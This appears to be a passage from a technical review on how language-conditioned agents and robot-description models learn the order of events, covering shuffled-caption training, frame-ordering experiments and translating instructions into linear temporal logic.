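Fujiwara and colleagues also tested a model that generates movement from text, which is closer to what an agent does. They measured how often the model gave the recorded movement a higher probability with the true caption than with the shuffled one. It did so for 61.9% of movements with the original text-reading component, and for 89.9% with a component that had learned from shuffled captions. Some of the gain may come from the pronoun clue, but the result suggests that learning to reject shuffled descriptions can also make a model more sensitive to order when it acts on a description.

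A matching model can serve as a filter for descriptions. It could detect order errors that Kim and colleagues' score misses, since that score doesn't change when the frames are shuffled. The formula for the follower also applies to the filter, with q as the model's accuracy. If a teacher reverses 10% of descriptions, a filter with 85.7% accuracy would leave 1.8% reversed among those it kept, and one with 66.5% accuracy would leave 5.3%. The weaker filter would also discard a third of the correct descriptions. If the describer rarely reverses events, that loss would outweigh the benefit, and asking a stronger model to check the order would make more sense.

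Training with swapped captions also requires the original captions to have the correct order. If an original caption is already reversed, swapping it produces the true order, which the model then learns to reject.

### Ordering frames from robot videos

*RoboReason* trains models on recordings instead of captions, so the training doesn't depend on a teacher getting the order right. Anupam and colleagues shuffled frames from DROID videos, gave models a description of the task, and asked them to restore the order. The timestamps supply the correct answers. GPT-5 ordered three frames correctly at most 49% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and five frames at most 20% of the time. But GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models did far better at ordering events in EvOrderBench.

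The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on about 8,800 examples. Training on the correct answers raised its accuracy on three frames from 18.0% to 50.7%. Reinforcement learning raised it only to 22.7%, even though the reward gave partial credit based on how many pairs of frames were in the wrong order. In a smaller experiment with two other models and 700 examples, reinforcement learning helped slightly and training on correct answers didn't help. The best method may depend on the model and the amount of data.

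Learning to order frames brought little benefit on other tasks. After training on correct answers, Qwen3-VL's score on multiple-choice questions about robot failures fell from 62.6% to 60.2%, and its score on a spatial reasoning test stayed the same. Anupam and colleagues didn't test whether the model wrote better descriptions. A describer normally receives its frames in the right order, so it may hardly need the skill.

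It could even strengthen the bias toward the usual order. The DROID videos show people completing tasks, so later frames normally show more progress. A model can learn to put the frames with more progress last, which works for a competent operator but not for a partly trained robot that closes a box and then opens it again. A safer training set would include failed attempts and tasks done in unusual orders.

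Anupam and colleagues also tried asking models to compare two frames at a time, then building the full order from the answers. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 47% to 42% on three frames and from 19% to 8% on five. For a description with several steps, checking each pair separately may therefore work less well than asking about the whole sequence.

### Leaving the order open

When a recording doesn't show which step came first, training can't make the describer's answer reliable. The best models in EvOrderBench usually recognised such cases when "unclear" was one of the answer choices, so a prompt for writing descriptions should also let the describer say the order is unclear.

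An empty description, like those in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, avoids a false statement but discards everything the describer knows. "It pressed red and blue" keeps the names of the steps, but a learner may read "and" as "and then". A describer who is unsure of the order could instead write the label as a request, "press red and blue in either order". Both orders fulfil this request, so the label is correct whichever one the robot used. It also teaches the agent a useful phrase and keeps unclear cases out of the examples that teach "then".

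Withholding the order of events can skew the training data if it happens more often for some executions than for others. If a describer states the order when the robot does the usual thing but withholds it when the robot does something unexpected, everything it writes will be true, but the training data will rarely describe the unusual order. Developers can check for this by comparing how often the describer withholds the order for usual and unusual executions whose order they know.

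### Translating instructions into logic

An agent can also avoid confusion about connectives if a translator turns each instruction into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its basic statements, such as "red has been pressed" (r) or "blue has been pressed" (b), are true or false at each step. Its operators include "next", "until" (U), "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). "Press red, then blue" can become

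(¬b U r) ∧ ◇b,

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words, blue stays unpressed until red has been pressed, and blue is pressed eventually. "Press blue after red" and "before you press blue, press red" have the same translation. "Press red and blue" becomes ◇r ∧ ◇b, which allows either order. "Stop before you hit the wall" can become ¬h U s, where h means hitting the wall and s means stopping. This formula doesn't require the robot to hit the wall. Adding □¬h, "never hit the wall", would make the speaker's likely wish explicit.

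In a process called progression, a program can update the formula after each step so that it contains only what remains to be done. If the robot presses red first, the first part of (¬b U r) ∧ ◇b is complete, and ◇b remains. If it presses blue first, the first part becomes false and the program detects the violation at once. Progression could also help an agent that understands an instruction but loses track of which steps it has finished, because the agent no longer has to remember them.

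Tuli, Li and colleagues, in *Instruction Following in Text-Based Games*, tested this approach in a text-only cooking game. They first examined GATA, an existing agent that was supposed to read a cookbook and follow the recipe. In the settings they tested, it opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games. Removing the instructions from the game hardly changed its results, so it had been earning points without following them.

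Tuli and colleagues then added a simple translator that turns the game's instructions into formulas, which works because the game's text is easy to parse. The agent receives the current formula as text, along with its observations. It earns an extra point for completing an instruction and loses one for violating it, and a violation can end the episode. GATA's own record of the game, which lists facts such as the ingredients the player holds, determines which statements are true.

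The researchers report that their new agent outperformed GATA, but the game hardly tests whether the agent can follow an order stated in language. Their recipe formulas have the form ◇p₁ ∧ ◇p₂ ∧ …, which accepts the steps in any order, and the game enforces whatever order cooking requires. The formulas impose an order only at the start, when the agent has to reach the kitchen and read the cookbook. The gain probably comes from having a clear list of the remaining steps.

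The method also requires the translator, instead of the agent, to understand connectives. If the translator reads "blue after red" as blue first, the agent will get a penalty for pressing the buttons in the right order. The system must also detect events reliably, which is easy in a text game or a software log, but a robot may have to judge from its cameras whether the label is on the box.

The same formulas could check a teacher's descriptions without anyone repeating the task. A program would translate each description into a formula and test it against a log of the execution. If the robot pressed red first, the log would violate the formula for "press blue, then red", and the program could reject the description or return it to the teacher. If the translation and log are accurate, this check would catch every reversal of logged steps, even when their order doesn't affect the final state.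 If the log identifies every step, a program could write the description itself, so the check would be more useful for a robot that records only some events, such as its gripper closing, and relies on a teacher to describe the rest.
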